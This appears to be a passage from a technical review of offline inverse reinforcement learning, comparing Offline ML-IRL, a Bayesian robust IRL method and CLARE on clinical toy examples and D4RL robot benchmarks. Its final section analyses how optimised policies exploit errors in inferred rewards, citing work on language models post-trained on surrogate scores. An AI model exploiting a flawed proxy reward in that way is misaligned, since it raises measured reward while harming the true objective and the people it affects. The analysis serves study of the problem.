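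$$\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V_\theta(s_0)].$$

What fails to cancel is the difference between the value the model expects after each expert decision and the value that really follows. Summed over the expert's entries, it satisfies

$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)|\le\frac{\gamma C_v}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_E}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'|s,a)-\hat P(s'|s,a)\big|\Big],$$

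where $C_v$ bounds the state values and $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure.

The average on the right covers only state-action pairs that the expert visits, weighted by how often it visits them. In the ward, an error of ten percentage points in the chance that a stable, untreated patient stays stable adds 0.17 to this average. The same error in the success rate of treatment adds 0.01, and in the recovery rate of untreated unwell patients 0.002. Errors about states that the clinicians never reach add nothing. The diverse data therefore need to cover the expert's own state-action pairs, and the paper concludes that covering everything else would be redundant for this purpose.

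For finite problems, the paper works out how many transitions are needed for the fitted reward's likelihood to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and with the number of state-action pairs the expert visits times the number of states it visits. It also grows with $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 1 for the ward's discount of 0.5 and about 9,800 for 0.99.

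The coverage condition is stricter than it sounds, because every pair the expert ever visits must have enough entries. In the ward, that means all four pairs, including the 12 untreated unwell patients, although the bound gives them very little weight. The theorem also guarantees only a high likelihood, which many rewards share. To show that the fitted policy is close to the expert's, the paper assumes the expert is soft-optimal in the learned model with its penalty, but real clinicians work in the real ward, which has no penalty for gaps in the hospital's database.

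### The gradient and the alternating algorithm

The gradient of the surrogate likelihood has a simple form. It is the expert's discounted sum of reward gradients minus the same sum along trajectories that the current policy generates in the model:

$$\nabla\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

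For a linear reward, this is the difference in feature expectations used in the maximum-entropy contest, but with simulated trajectories instead of trials on patients. If both ward penalties start at zero, the soft-optimal policy treats half of all patients. Its rollouts average 0.08 unwell steps and 1.00 treatments, while the clinicians' patients average 0.12 and 0.28. The first update therefore adds a large penalty for treatment and a small bonus for illness. The bonus becomes a penalty in later rounds, once the treatment penalty has made the simulated policy treat less often.

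Solving the lower level fully after every update would take too long, so the algorithm alternates:

1. Train the ensemble on the diverse data and fix the penalty $U$.
2. Improve the policy for the current reward inside the model.
3. Sample one expert trajectory from the record and one trajectory from the policy in the model.
4. Move the reward parameters a small step along the difference between their reward gradients, and return to step 2.

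The reward must change slowly enough for the policy to keep up. The paper proves that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds, down to a floor set by errors in the estimated $Q$. With a linear reward, any point where the gradient is zero is an optimal solution to the surrogate problem. For the neural-network rewards in the experiments, the proof shows only that the algorithm approaches a point with zero gradient, which may not be optimal.

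### Results on the simulated robots

The experiments used three simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, a standard collection of recorded data for offline learning. Its "medium" datasets come from a half-trained policy, its "medium-replay" datasets from everything a policy tried on the way to a set level of performance, and its "medium-expert" datasets mix mediocre and expert data. The researchers hid the rewards and supplied 5,000 expert transitions, or five trajectories, separately. Average returns over six runs were:

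| Diverse data | Robot | Offline ML-IRL | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Hopper | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| Medium | Half-cheetah | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| Medium | Walker | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |
| Medium-replay | Hopper | 3,046 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| Medium-replay | Half-cheetah | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| Medium-replay | Walker | 3,995 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |
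| Medium-expert | Hopper | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| Medium-expert | Half-cheetah | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| Medium-expert | Walker | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

ValueDICE imitates the expert by estimating ratios of occupancy measures, without an explicit reward. It and the clone used only the expert data, so their scores do not change with the diverse data. (The paper also compares its method with CLARE, whose scores the next section takes up.)

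Offline ML-IRL did best where the diverse data contained expert behaviour, as the theory predicts. With medium-expert data, it reached 92% of the expert's return on half-cheetah and 95% on hopper, but only 78% on walker. With medium data on hopper, it did worse than both ValueDICE and behavioural cloning. The standard deviations across runs there were 717 for Offline ML-IRL and 539 for ValueDICE, so the ranking of those two is uncertain.

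The number of demonstrations made little difference to Offline ML-IRL on half-cheetah. With medium-expert data, it scored 10,812 from one expert trajectory and 11,276 from ten, while the clone's score rose from 2,799 to 4,936. On hopper, the clone's score rose from 844 to 3,237, overtaking Offline ML-IRL run with either medium or medium-replay data. The learned model is most useful when demonstrations are scarce, and simple tasks with plenty of demonstrations may not need it.

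Neither baseline can learn from the diverse data, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of inferring a reward from the benefit of having perhaps a million extra transitions. A fairer baseline would have been offline reinforcement learning with a classifier-based score such as ORIL's as the reward. The researchers also took MOPO's main settings, including the size of the penalty, from earlier work that had tuned them for performance, whereas a hospital would have to choose them without that tuning.

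The researchers also tested whether the reward transfers to another dataset. They learned a reward from the medium-expert data, used it to label every transition in the medium-replay data, and ran MOPO on the result. The returns were similar to those from running Offline ML-IRL directly on the medium-replay data. This shows that the reward is useful on transitions other than those used to train its dynamics model, as an analyst would need when scoring a second set of records from the same hospital. The robots and their physics were the same in both datasets, so the test doesn't show whether a reward would transfer to a new drug or a different patient population.

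### An expert with its own dynamics model

Offline ML-IRL fits the dynamics once and then treats them as what the expert knew. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to joint estimation with neural networks. They give the expert an internal dynamics model $\hat P$ and a prior that says how accurate it probably is. The best estimate maximises

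$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{record}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)+\kappa\log\hat P_\theta(s'|s,a)\big].$$

The weight $\kappa$ represents the analyst's confidence that the expert understood the environment. A large $\kappa$ requires the expert's beliefs to match the recorded outcomes, while a $\kappa$ near zero allows any beliefs that make the expert's choices look sensible. Wei and colleagues warn that without such a restriction, nobody can tell whether a choice reflects a high reward or overoptimistic beliefs. The ward's three rows illustrate this problem.

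When $\kappa$ is large, the objective reduces to the expert's total reward in the real environment minus the learner's value in the estimated one, and training adjusts both the reward and the dynamics. The prior constrains the dynamics only on recorded transitions, so elsewhere training can improve the objective by making the learner's actions turn out badly. The learned model therefore becomes pessimistic about whatever the data lacks, which is useful and requires no explicit penalty.

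Wei and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid where the expert's only goal was to reach one corner. Expressed as the probability that a cell is the target, the true reward is 1.00 at that corner. The method's estimate there was 0.21 with $\kappa=0.001$, 0.43 with $\kappa=0.5$ and 0.41 with $\kappa=10$. Fitting the dynamics first and the reward afterwards gave 0.36. At the lowest setting, the learned model also predicted impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, which is the overoptimism that the prior is meant to prevent. Wei and colleagues say this setting corresponds roughly to the method of Herman and colleagues, but that is a little unfair, since Herman and colleagues gave choices and recorded transitions equal weight.

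On the three simulated robots, with ten expert trajectories, the two versions of the method beat the alternatives in six of nine settings. They lost clearly to Offline ML-IRL on half-cheetah with medium-replay data, probably because few of those entries resemble the expert's and the worst case became too pessimistic. The scores for the other methods came from the Offline ML-IRL paper, not from new runs. The more exact version swung between near-optimal and mediocre performance during training, which would be a problem for an analyst who has no simulator for deciding when to stop.

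Their bound on the gap between the learner's return and the expert's shows why they insist on accurate dynamics. It multiplies the policy's error by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the square root of the dynamics error by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which are 100 and 10,000 at a discount of 0.99. The bound also assumes that the learner does not visit any state-action pair far more often than the expert does.

In the robot experiments, Wei and colleagues assumed that the expert understood the environment well, and they left biased demonstrators to future work. Evidence about clinicians' beliefs has to come from outside the record. Treatment guidelines and trial results from the period give some indication of what doctors expected a drug to do. If a trial changed those expectations halfway through the record, the clinicians' response could help separate their beliefs from their preferences, much as a change in the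 environment helps identify the reward.

### Whether the penalty belongs in the fit

Kang regards the estimator in Offline ML-IRL as a neural-network version of a 1993 econometric method by Hotz and Miller, which computes values in closed form from estimated transitions and choice probabilities. Offline ML-IRL replaces the closed form with a loop that solves a planning problem for each new reward, and it still needs a transition model of a high-dimensional state. The uncertainty penalty is the only new part he finds useful. He calls it "orthogonal to the underlying estimator", meaning that it could be added to any method, including his own GLADIUS.

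This seems right as a description of the algorithm, since $U$ is just a number added to the reward inside the planning step, but it matters where the analyst adds it. Suppose the ward's analyst uses the correct dynamics and subtracts a penalty of 1 whenever an unwell patient goes untreated, because that is the rarest entry in the record. The fit to the clinicians' choices is still perfect, but the illness penalty drops from 11.4 to 7.6 and the treatment penalty from 3.1 to 2.8. The uncertainty penalty now accounts for part of the clinicians' reluctance to leave patients untreated, so a smaller illness penalty is enough to explain the rest. If the analyst reports the fitted reward without the uncertainty penalty, the soft-optimal policy treats 57% of unwell patients instead of 80%.

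The pessimistic dynamics of Wei and colleagues can have the same effect. In the variant of the ward where clinicians never treat stable patients, treatment makes those patients ill under the worst-case dynamics, which explains the clinicians' restraint without a treatment penalty.

Subtracting a penalty during the fit makes sense if the clinicians avoided treatments because they were unsure of the effects. But the penalty measures how little the record shows about a treatment, and a clinician may know a drug well from training or from another hospital. To learn what clinicians value, it is better to fit the reward without a penalty, for example with GenPQR, and subtract the penalty only when optimising a policy on that reward. Analysts who use Offline ML-IRL should refit it with several penalty sizes and report how much the reward changes.

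## Lowering the reward where the data are thin

Offline ML-IRL, from the previous section, penalizes uncertainty in the planner and keeps that penalty separate from the reward. CLARE, by Yue and colleagues, accounts for uncertainty in the reward itself. When it fits the reward, it raises the values of state-action pairs whose outcomes the dynamics model predicts well and lowers the values of those the model predicts badly. The planner then needs no uncertainty penalty, because the reward already discourages it from leaving the well-covered region. The drawback is that the learned reward mixes the expert's preferences with the dataset's coverage, and the two can't be separated later.

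### The loss, term by term

CLARE alternates between improving a policy inside a learned dynamics model and updating the reward. The reward update lowers this loss:

$$L(r|\pi)=Z_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^\pi}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho^E}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho^D}[\beta(s,a)\,r(s,a)]+Z_\beta\,\psi(r).$$

The first term lowers the reward on state-action pairs that the current policy visits in the model, where $\hat\rho^\pi$ is the policy's simulated occupancy measure. The second term raises the reward on the expert data, $\tilde\rho^E$. The third covers the combined expert and diverse data, $\tilde\rho^D$, and gives each entry a weight $\beta$ that raises its reward if positive and lowers it if negative. The last term, in practice the average squared reward, keeps the rewards small. The factor $Z_\beta$, which is 1 plus the average weight, keeps the terms in balance.

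If every weight is 0, this is the maximum-entropy contest from the first section, played inside the learned model. Otherwise, Yue and colleagues prove that the contest pulls the policy towards a different target from the expert's occupancy measure:

$$\frac{\tilde\rho^E+\beta\,\tilde\rho^D}{Z_\beta}.$$

The weights therefore decide whose behaviour the policy should imitate, and where.

### The weights in a worked example

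To set the weights, CLARE computes an uncertainty $c(s,a)$ for each entry from an ensemble of dynamics networks and compares it with a threshold $u$ that the analyst chooses. Write $D$ for the number of entries in the record, $D_E$ for the number of expert entries, $N'$ for the number of entries at or below the threshold and $N''$ for the number of expert entries above it. The weights are

$$\beta(s,a)=\begin{cases}N''D/(N'D_E) & \text{if } c(s,a)\le u,\\ -D/D_E & \text{if } c(s,a)>u \text{ and the entry is the expert's},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

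Suppose a dataset has 10,000 entries, 5,000 of them from the expert, and that 8,000 entries fall at or below the uncertainty threshold while 500 expert entries lie above it. Each entry at or below the threshold gets a weight of $500\times10{,}000/(8{,}000\times5{,}000)=0.125$, whether or not it came from the expert. Each expert entry above the threshold gets $-10{,}000/5{,}000=-2$.

| Kind of entry | Number | Weight | Share of expert data | Share of target |
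|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, accurate | 4,500 | +0.125 | 90% | 95.6% |
| Expert, uncertain | 500 | −2 | 10% | 0% |
| Diverse, accurate | 3,500 | +0.125 | 0% | 4.4% |
| Diverse, uncertain | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each entry is one ten-thousandth of the record, so the positive weights add $8{,}000\times0.125/10{,}000=0.1$ to the target and the negative weights remove $500\times2/10{,}000=0.1$. These amounts are equal for any threshold that leaves some accurate entries, because both simplify to $N''/D_E$, the fraction of expert entries that the threshold rejects. The average weight is therefore 0, and $Z_\beta$ is 1.

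In effect, CLARE removes the expert's uncertain entries and spreads their share of the target evenly over all the accurate entries, including those in the diverse data. Here the diverse data receive only 4.4% of the target. Their share can never exceed the fraction of expert entries removed, but it approaches that fraction when the diverse data greatly outnumber the expert's.

### The bound behind the weights

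The weights come from an upper bound on how much return the learned policy loses against the expert. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, and $J$ is the average reward per step under a policy's occupancy measure, the bound is

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(T,\hat T)\big]+2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat\rho^\pi,\tilde\rho^E)+2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde\rho^E,\rho^E).$$

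$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. The model-error part is the gap between the real dynamics $T$ and the learned dynamics $\hat T$, averaged over the state-action pairs the policy visits in the model. It shrinks as the dataset contains more entries for those pairs, whether or not they come from the expert. The imitation part measures how far the policy's simulated behaviour is from the expert's recorded behaviour. The sampling part is the difference between the expert's recorded and true behaviour, and only more expert data can reduce it.

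The policy can lower the model-error part by avoiding pairs the model predicts badly, but if the expert visited those pairs, avoiding them increases the imitation part. Moving a share $m$ of the target from one pair to another adds $2m$ to the imitation part. The move therefore lowers the total only if the weighted error, which is the multiplier times the model error on a pair, is more than 2 higher at the old pair than at the new one. Yue and colleagues derive their ideal weights from this rule. They drop the expert's pairs whose weighted error exceeds the lowest by more than 2, give the freed share to the pairs with the lowest weighted error, and leave the other weights unchanged.

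This rule gets stricter as the discount rises. At the 0.99 used in the experiments, the multiplier $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 198, so the rule drops an expert pair once its model error exceeds the lowest by about one percentage point. At the ward's discount of 0.5, the multiplier is 2, no pair's penalty can exceed 2, and the rule never drops anything. The multiplier also makes the bound weak. At a discount of 0.99, an average model error of 0.01 adds 1.98 to the bound, and the return gap can't exceed 2 anyway.

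The true model error is unknown in real problems, so the practical version replaces it with $c(s,a)$, the largest variance that any network in the ensemble predicts. It also replaces the rule's three bands with the single cut at $u$. As a result, $u$ doesn't estimate any quantity in the theory, and the bound gives no guidance on its value. A smaller $u$ makes CLARE more conservative but discards more of the expert's decisions.

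### Results on the simulated robots

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four D4RL robots, averaging over seven random seeds. They sampled individual transitions at random from the datasets, so even a small sample came from many episodes. The table shows CLARE's returns for four mixtures of data, next to the average returns of the medium and expert data.

| Robot | 5,000 expert | 5,000 expert + 5,000 random | 5,000 expert + 5,000 medium | 10,000 expert | Medium data | Expert data |
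|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,858 | 2,874 | 3,613 | 4,991 | 3,496 | 5,010 |
| Hopper | 1,886 | 1,892 | 2,135 | 2,605 | 1,423 | 3,603 |
| Ant | 1,978 | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,940 | 3,969 | 5,173 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,714 | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,975 | 4,668 | 10,749 |

CLARE did best on the walker with expert data alone, where it nearly equalled the expert, while behaviour cloning scored 1,666 and IQ-Learn 2,445. Over the three settings with 10,000 entries on each robot, CLARE had the highest score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was the hopper with expert data alone, where IQ-Learn scored 2,854 and CLARE 2,605. On the half-cheetah, CLARE beat every other method but reached less than half of the expert's return.

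Adding 5,000 random entries to 5,000 expert ones changed the score by less than 1% on three robots and cut it by a third on the half-cheetah. Adding medium data raised the score on every robot, but on the walker, the ant and the half-cheetah the new scores were within 5% of the average return of the half-trained policy that produced the medium data. CLARE may have learned mostly to imitate that policy. In a further experiment with 50,000 medium entries, the half-cheetah's return stayed near 5,000 with up to 10,000 expert entries, then rose to 7,866 with 20,000 and 10,930 with 50,000, which fits this explanation.

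These results are optimistic because Yue and colleagues tried $u$ values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept whichever scored highest in each experiment, which requires running the policies in the simulator. The best value was 0.6 in nine of the twelve experiments and 0.4 in the other three. On the walker with random data, the return was 2,990 at 0.6 and 1,083 at 0.8. A hospital without a simulator could not use returns to find out that it had picked the wrong value.

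### The plain combination that failed

The same experiments included a baseline called MOMAX, which fits the reward by the ordinary maximum-entropy method and finds each policy with COMBO, a conservative offline planner. MOMAX failed in all twelve settings, never scoring above 114. On the walker with expert data, it scored 23, compared with 4,991 for CLARE.

MOMAX applied caution only in the planner, but its collapse can't show that cautious planning is insufficient. Offline ML-IRL also combines reward learning with a cautious planner, and it came close to the expert on two robots. CAMERON, from the section on scoring unlabelled records, worked with COMBO itself. An ablation gives more direct evidence for putting caution in the reward, since CLARE did worse and trained less stably without its weights.

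CLARE also builds some caution into its planner. The policy's training objective includes a behaviour-cloning term, with a weight of 0.25, that rewards choosing the recorded actions in a subset of the data. Yue and colleagues added it to speed up training and say it has no theoretical guarantee. If that subset comes mostly from mediocre decision-makers, the term pulls the policy towards their behaviour regardless of the reward.

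### A second set of scores for CLARE

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, the paper that introduced Offline ML-IRL, reports very different results from running CLARE's official code on three of the same robots. Both columns below use 5,000 expert transitions with medium data, and their headings differ only in the amount of medium data.

| Robot | CLARE in its own paper, 50,000 medium entries | CLARE in the Offline ML-IRL paper, 1 million medium entries | Offline ML-IRL, 1 million medium entries |
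|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,632 | 237 | 3,989 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,978 | 841 | 7,641 |
| Hopper | 2,273 | 3,015 | 2,453 |

On the hopper, CLARE scored higher in the Offline ML-IRL paper than in its own, and it also outperformed Offline ML-IRL. On the walker, its score in the Offline ML-IRL paper was more than 90% lower than in its own.

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* attributes the poor scores to the large share of diverse data. It says this makes CLARE match the visits of everyone in the record and so copy weak behaviour. By the formula for the weights, this is true only to the extent that the threshold rejects the expert's entries. Suppose it accepts 800,000 of the million medium entries. If it rejects 10% of the 5,000 expert entries, the medium data make up 9.9% of the target, and if it rejects half, they make up 49.8%. High rejection is plausible because the dynamics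 model in this test was trained on the diverse data alone, while CLARE's own paper trained it on all the data. A model trained only on data from a half-trained walker probably predicts an expert walker's motion badly.

Copying can't be the whole explanation. The medium walker data average about 3,500 by Yue and colleagues' count, so a faithful copy would score thousands, not 237. Even when half of the diverse data came from an expert, CLARE scored only 960 on the walker and 623 on the half-cheetah. The paper's other explanation fits better. A policy that matches the target inside an inaccurate model may behave quite differently on the real robot. Poor settings could also explain the low scores, and the paper does not report which threshold it used. Its half-cheetah scores for CLARE with 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations are identical to two decimal places on both the medium and the medium-replay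 data, so at least one set was probably carried over instead of rerun.

It would be a mistake to merge the two papers' tables into one ranking. In addition to the amount of medium data and the training of the dynamics model, they differ in these ways:

- CLARE's own tests used transitions drawn at random from D4RL's expert data. The other paper used five complete trajectories of 1,000 steps from an expert it had trained itself, whose half-cheetah scored 12,175 instead of 10,749.
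- Yue and colleagues tuned the threshold for each experiment. The rival paper used tuned settings for its own planner.
- IQ-Learn came second in many of CLARE's comparisons, but the other paper left it out because its performance was unstable.

A small expert sample beside a large log of ordinary care, recorded as whole stays, resembles the second test more than the first, so an analyst with such data should expect CLARE to be fragile. It is still worth trying, because one of the three robots, the hopper, gave the opposite result.

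### How caution changes the meaning of the reward

CLARE measures uncertainty by predicted variance, which includes the randomness of patients' responses. In the ward, treating an unwell patient works half the time, so if stable is coded as 0 and unwell as 1, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. Waiting with a stable patient has a variance of 0.09, and the other two state-action pairs have a variance of 0. CLARE rescales these variances to run from 0 to 1, which puts treating an unwell patient at 1 and everything else at 0.36 or less. With any of the three thresholds that Yue and colleagues tried, CLARE would reject the treatments of unwell patients and accept the rest.

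The table shows the effect on the fitted reward when the record contains only the clinicians' decisions and the dynamics model is exact. The entropy weight is 1 and the penalty on large rewards is the same as in the IQ-Learn example with $\alpha=1$, so the column without weights matches that example.

| State and action | Clinicians' occupancy | CLARE's target | Reward without weights | Reward with weights |
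|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, wait | 84.6% | 88.9% | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| Stable, treat | 9.4% | 9.9% | −1.42 | −1.39 |
| Unwell, wait | 1.2% | 1.3% | −0.72 | −1.57 |
| Unwell, treat | 4.8% | 0% | +0.30 | −1.53 |

Adding the weights reduces the difference in reward between treating an unwell patient and waiting from 1.02 to 0.04. Someone who took the last column to describe the clinicians' motives would conclude that they valued treatment almost entirely for the chance of recovery. The weights also reduce the share of unwell patients that the soft-optimal policy treats from 72% to 63%, further below the 80% that the clinicians treated.

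No policy could reach this target, because it has unwell patients present 1.3% of the time, all untreated, and untreated patients in this ward never recover. Yue and colleagues' derivation of the ideal weights searches over all distributions, including those that no policy can produce. The contest then settles on the nearest achievable behaviour, and the mismatch carries over into the reward. Measuring uncertainty by how much the networks disagree would avoid this error once the record holds enough treatments. Wei and colleagues note more generally that it takes difficult design choices to make such penalties detect unfamiliar entries, and their own method uses no penalty.

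Even when uncertainty is measured well, the learned reward depends on the dataset. Two analysts with the same expert data but different logs would reject different expert entries and raise the reward on different diverse ones. They would report different rewards for the same clinicians, partly because of how often other people happened to try each treatment.

The problem gets worse when the reward is reused at another hospital. Suppose the first hospital rarely used a drug and the second has thousands of patients on it. A planner that computes its own penalty from the second hospital's data would hardly penalise the drug. A reward fitted by CLARE at the first hospital would still give the drug a low value because data there were thin, and a user could not tell from the reward alone whether that value reflects caution or the clinicians' preference.

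Yue and colleagues tested the learned reward only on the same task. They trained a policy on it in the real simulator, where the policy could experiment freely, and found that training was more stable than with the true reward. They attribute this to the learned reward's conservatism, which penalises risk. This helps training, but it is also evidence that the learned reward contains something the true reward does not.

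Caution can reduce performance as well as clarity. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares planning for the worst plausible environment with a Bayesian approach, which plans for an average over plausible environments weighted by their likelihood. It proves that, under certain conditions on coverage, the Bayesian policy does better in the true environment when the dataset is small or covers a different region from the best policy. The proof concerns offline reinforcement learning with known rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to CLARE, but records of medical care often have both problems.

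If a hospital wants to know what its clinicians value, the previous section's advice to keep caution out of the fit applies even more strongly to CLARE. CLARE makes more sense when only the policy matters and the diverse data come from competent staff in amounts comparable to the expert data. Anyone who uses it should first list the expert decisions that the threshold rejects and show them to a clinician. If they are mostly difficult cases, the method is discarding the decisions where expertise matters most. Refitting at several thresholds then shows which reward entries depend on $u$, and those should be left out of any description of the clinicians' goals.

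## How a policy exploits errors in the inferred reward

CLARE's weights are one attempt to limit reward extrapolation error. Without such a limit, a reward error that barely affects the fit can determine the whole policy, because each state-action pair influences the fit in proportion to how often it occurs, while planning doesn't take that frequency into account.

### A small average error on a rare drug

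Suppose a clinic makes one treatment decision for each patient. In the recorded data, 49.95% of patients get a standard drug, with a true reward of +1, and 49.95% go untreated, with a true reward of −1. The remaining 0.1% get a rare drug that harms them, with a true reward of −5. The inferred reward is correct for the two common choices but assigns +5 to the rare drug.

The policy that maximises the inferred reward gives everyone the rare drug. Its predicted reward is +5 and its true reward is −5, an error of 10. The average error over the record is only $0.001\times10=0.01$, and the inferred and true rewards have a correlation of 0.95, a fit most analysts would accept. Giving everyone the standard drug would have given a true reward of +1.

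In general, the gap between a policy's predicted and true reward can be as large as the average error in the record times the largest ratio between the policy's visits to a pair and the record's visits to it:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\hat r-r]\big|\le\max_{s,a}\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_{\text{record}}(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{record}}\big[|\hat r-r|\big].$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the inferred reward. For the rare drug, the ratio is 1,000 and the gap is exactly 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

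Few planners go straight to the extreme. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study language models that developers train on a cheap automatic score because expert judgement, such as a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, costs too much. They assume that training multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta\hat r}$, where $\beta$ measures how hard the training optimises. The same rule, applied to the clinic's recorded choices, gives:

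| $\beta$ | Patients given the rare drug | Average inferred reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 1.13 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 43% | 2.69 | −1.66 |
| 2 | 85% | 4.41 | −4.13 |

The true reward rises at first because more patients get the standard drug, and it peaks at about 0.46 when $\beta$ is near 0.7. It then collapses while the inferred reward, the only one a hospital would see, keeps rising.

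Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this rise and fall in simulated grids, trees and random decision problems with up to 512 states. They optimised mixtures of the true reward and an unrelated one, and the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain the fall geometrically. A policy's return is a linear function of its occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces and corners. Optimisation moves along the surface towards a corner. If the two rewards point in roughly similar directions, the early movement improves both, but the best corner for the inferred reward may be a poor one for the true reward. In the clinic example, the solid has three corners, one for each policy of giving everybody the same choice.

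Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the loss from optimising the wrong reward:

$$J(\pi_r)-J(\pi_{\hat r})\le\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\sup_{t}\max_x\frac{\pi_{r_t}(x)}{\rho(x)}\Big)\operatorname{Var}_\rho(r-\hat r).$$

$J$ is the true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, $\rho$ is the distribution of the labelled data, and $r_t$ runs from the inferred reward to the true one. At $\beta=1$ in the clinic, the variance of the error is 0.1 and the largest ratio is 88, so the bound on the loss is 4.4, while the actual loss is 0.79. A small training error therefore guarantees a small loss only if the data cover the regions that optimisation moves the policy towards.

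More data of the same kind corrects these errors slowly. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a case with one good output and many rare bad ones that the score overrates, where each expert label corrects the score for only one output. Suppose 100 bad outputs together make up 0.1% of the starting model's output, the score gives them +1 instead of −1, and $\beta$ is 10. Their theorem implies that even with 71,000 labels on typical outputs, there is a 95% probability that the optimised model would still produce bad outputs more than 70% of the time. About 1,500 labels would be enough if they came from a distribution designed to cover whatever the optimised model might produce. An analyst with a fixed record can't choose which outputs are labelled, so a record twice as long may fix very little.

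Counting entries does not necessarily help either. In a record of a million patients, 1,000 would have received the rare drug. A method that penalises only actions with few entries would not reduce the drug's inferred reward, because the record documents its effects on patients well.

Some errors are harmless when a policy makes only one decision per patient. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for single decisions that depends only on the error left after subtracting the average error in each context. If the inferred reward is too high by 3 for every treatment of one patient, the ranking of that patient's treatments does not change. Over several decisions the same error matters, because a policy can steer patients into the state with the inflated rewards.

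### Choosing the best of ten guesses

The second kind of error can happen even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose the expert always uses one treatment, whose true value is 1, and never uses ten others, each with a true value of 0. The model can estimate the value of the expert's treatment almost exactly from the record, but it has to extrapolate for the other ten, and those estimates scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

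Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, so a policy that picks the highest estimate will usually pick a treatment whose value the model has overestimated. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the estimates for untried actions. The last two rows of the table show the effect of a penalty of 2 when one of the ten treatments has a true value of 2, which is better than the expert's treatment.

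| | No penalty | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the best-looking untried treatment | 1.54 | −0.46 |
| Chance that the policy picks an untried treatment | 82% | 1.3% |
| Average true value of its choice | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Chance of picking the better treatment, if there is one | 66% | 16% |
| Average true value of its choice in that case | 1.36 | 1.15 |

The penalty helps if the expert was right to avoid these treatments, but if one of them is better, the penalty usually keeps the policy from choosing it. With these numbers, the penalty improves results on average unless the analyst is more than about 79% sure that one of the ten is worth 2. Few people would be that sure about treatments that experienced clinicians never use, except perhaps a drug that came onto the market after the record ended.

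The right penalty depends on the number of untried options. Combining a few drugs at several doses can easily produce 100 of them. The highest inferred reward among those 100 averages 2.5, and with a penalty of 2 the policy still chooses one of them 13% of the time.

Long-run values make this worse, because each estimate includes the estimate for the next state. Suppose every state offers the same eleven treatments, the treatments don't affect which state comes next, and the discount is 0.9. Without a penalty, the policy's predicted value is 15.9, but its true value is 1.8. Always using the expert's treatment is worth 10. An online learner would try the overrated treatments and correct its estimates, but as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, an offline learner has no way to check.

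When actions are continuous, as doses are, a fitted value that rises with the dose inside the data can keep rising outside it, because there are no data there to correct it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) fitted values to recorded actions and then trained a policy to maximise them. The recorded actions had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8, but the policy's actions almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range.

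### What staying close to the record guarantees

A planner can limit both problems by staying near the recorded behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out how near. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $c$ with the true reward over the state-action pairs that some base policy visits, and hackable if the best policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy. The clinic's inferred reward meets both definitions, with $c=0.95$ and the recorded behaviour as the base policy.

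Their theorem gives a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the base policy:

$$\frac{J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_0,r)}{\sigma_r}\ge\frac1c\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat r)-J(\pi_0,\hat r)}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\rho_\pi\|\rho_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

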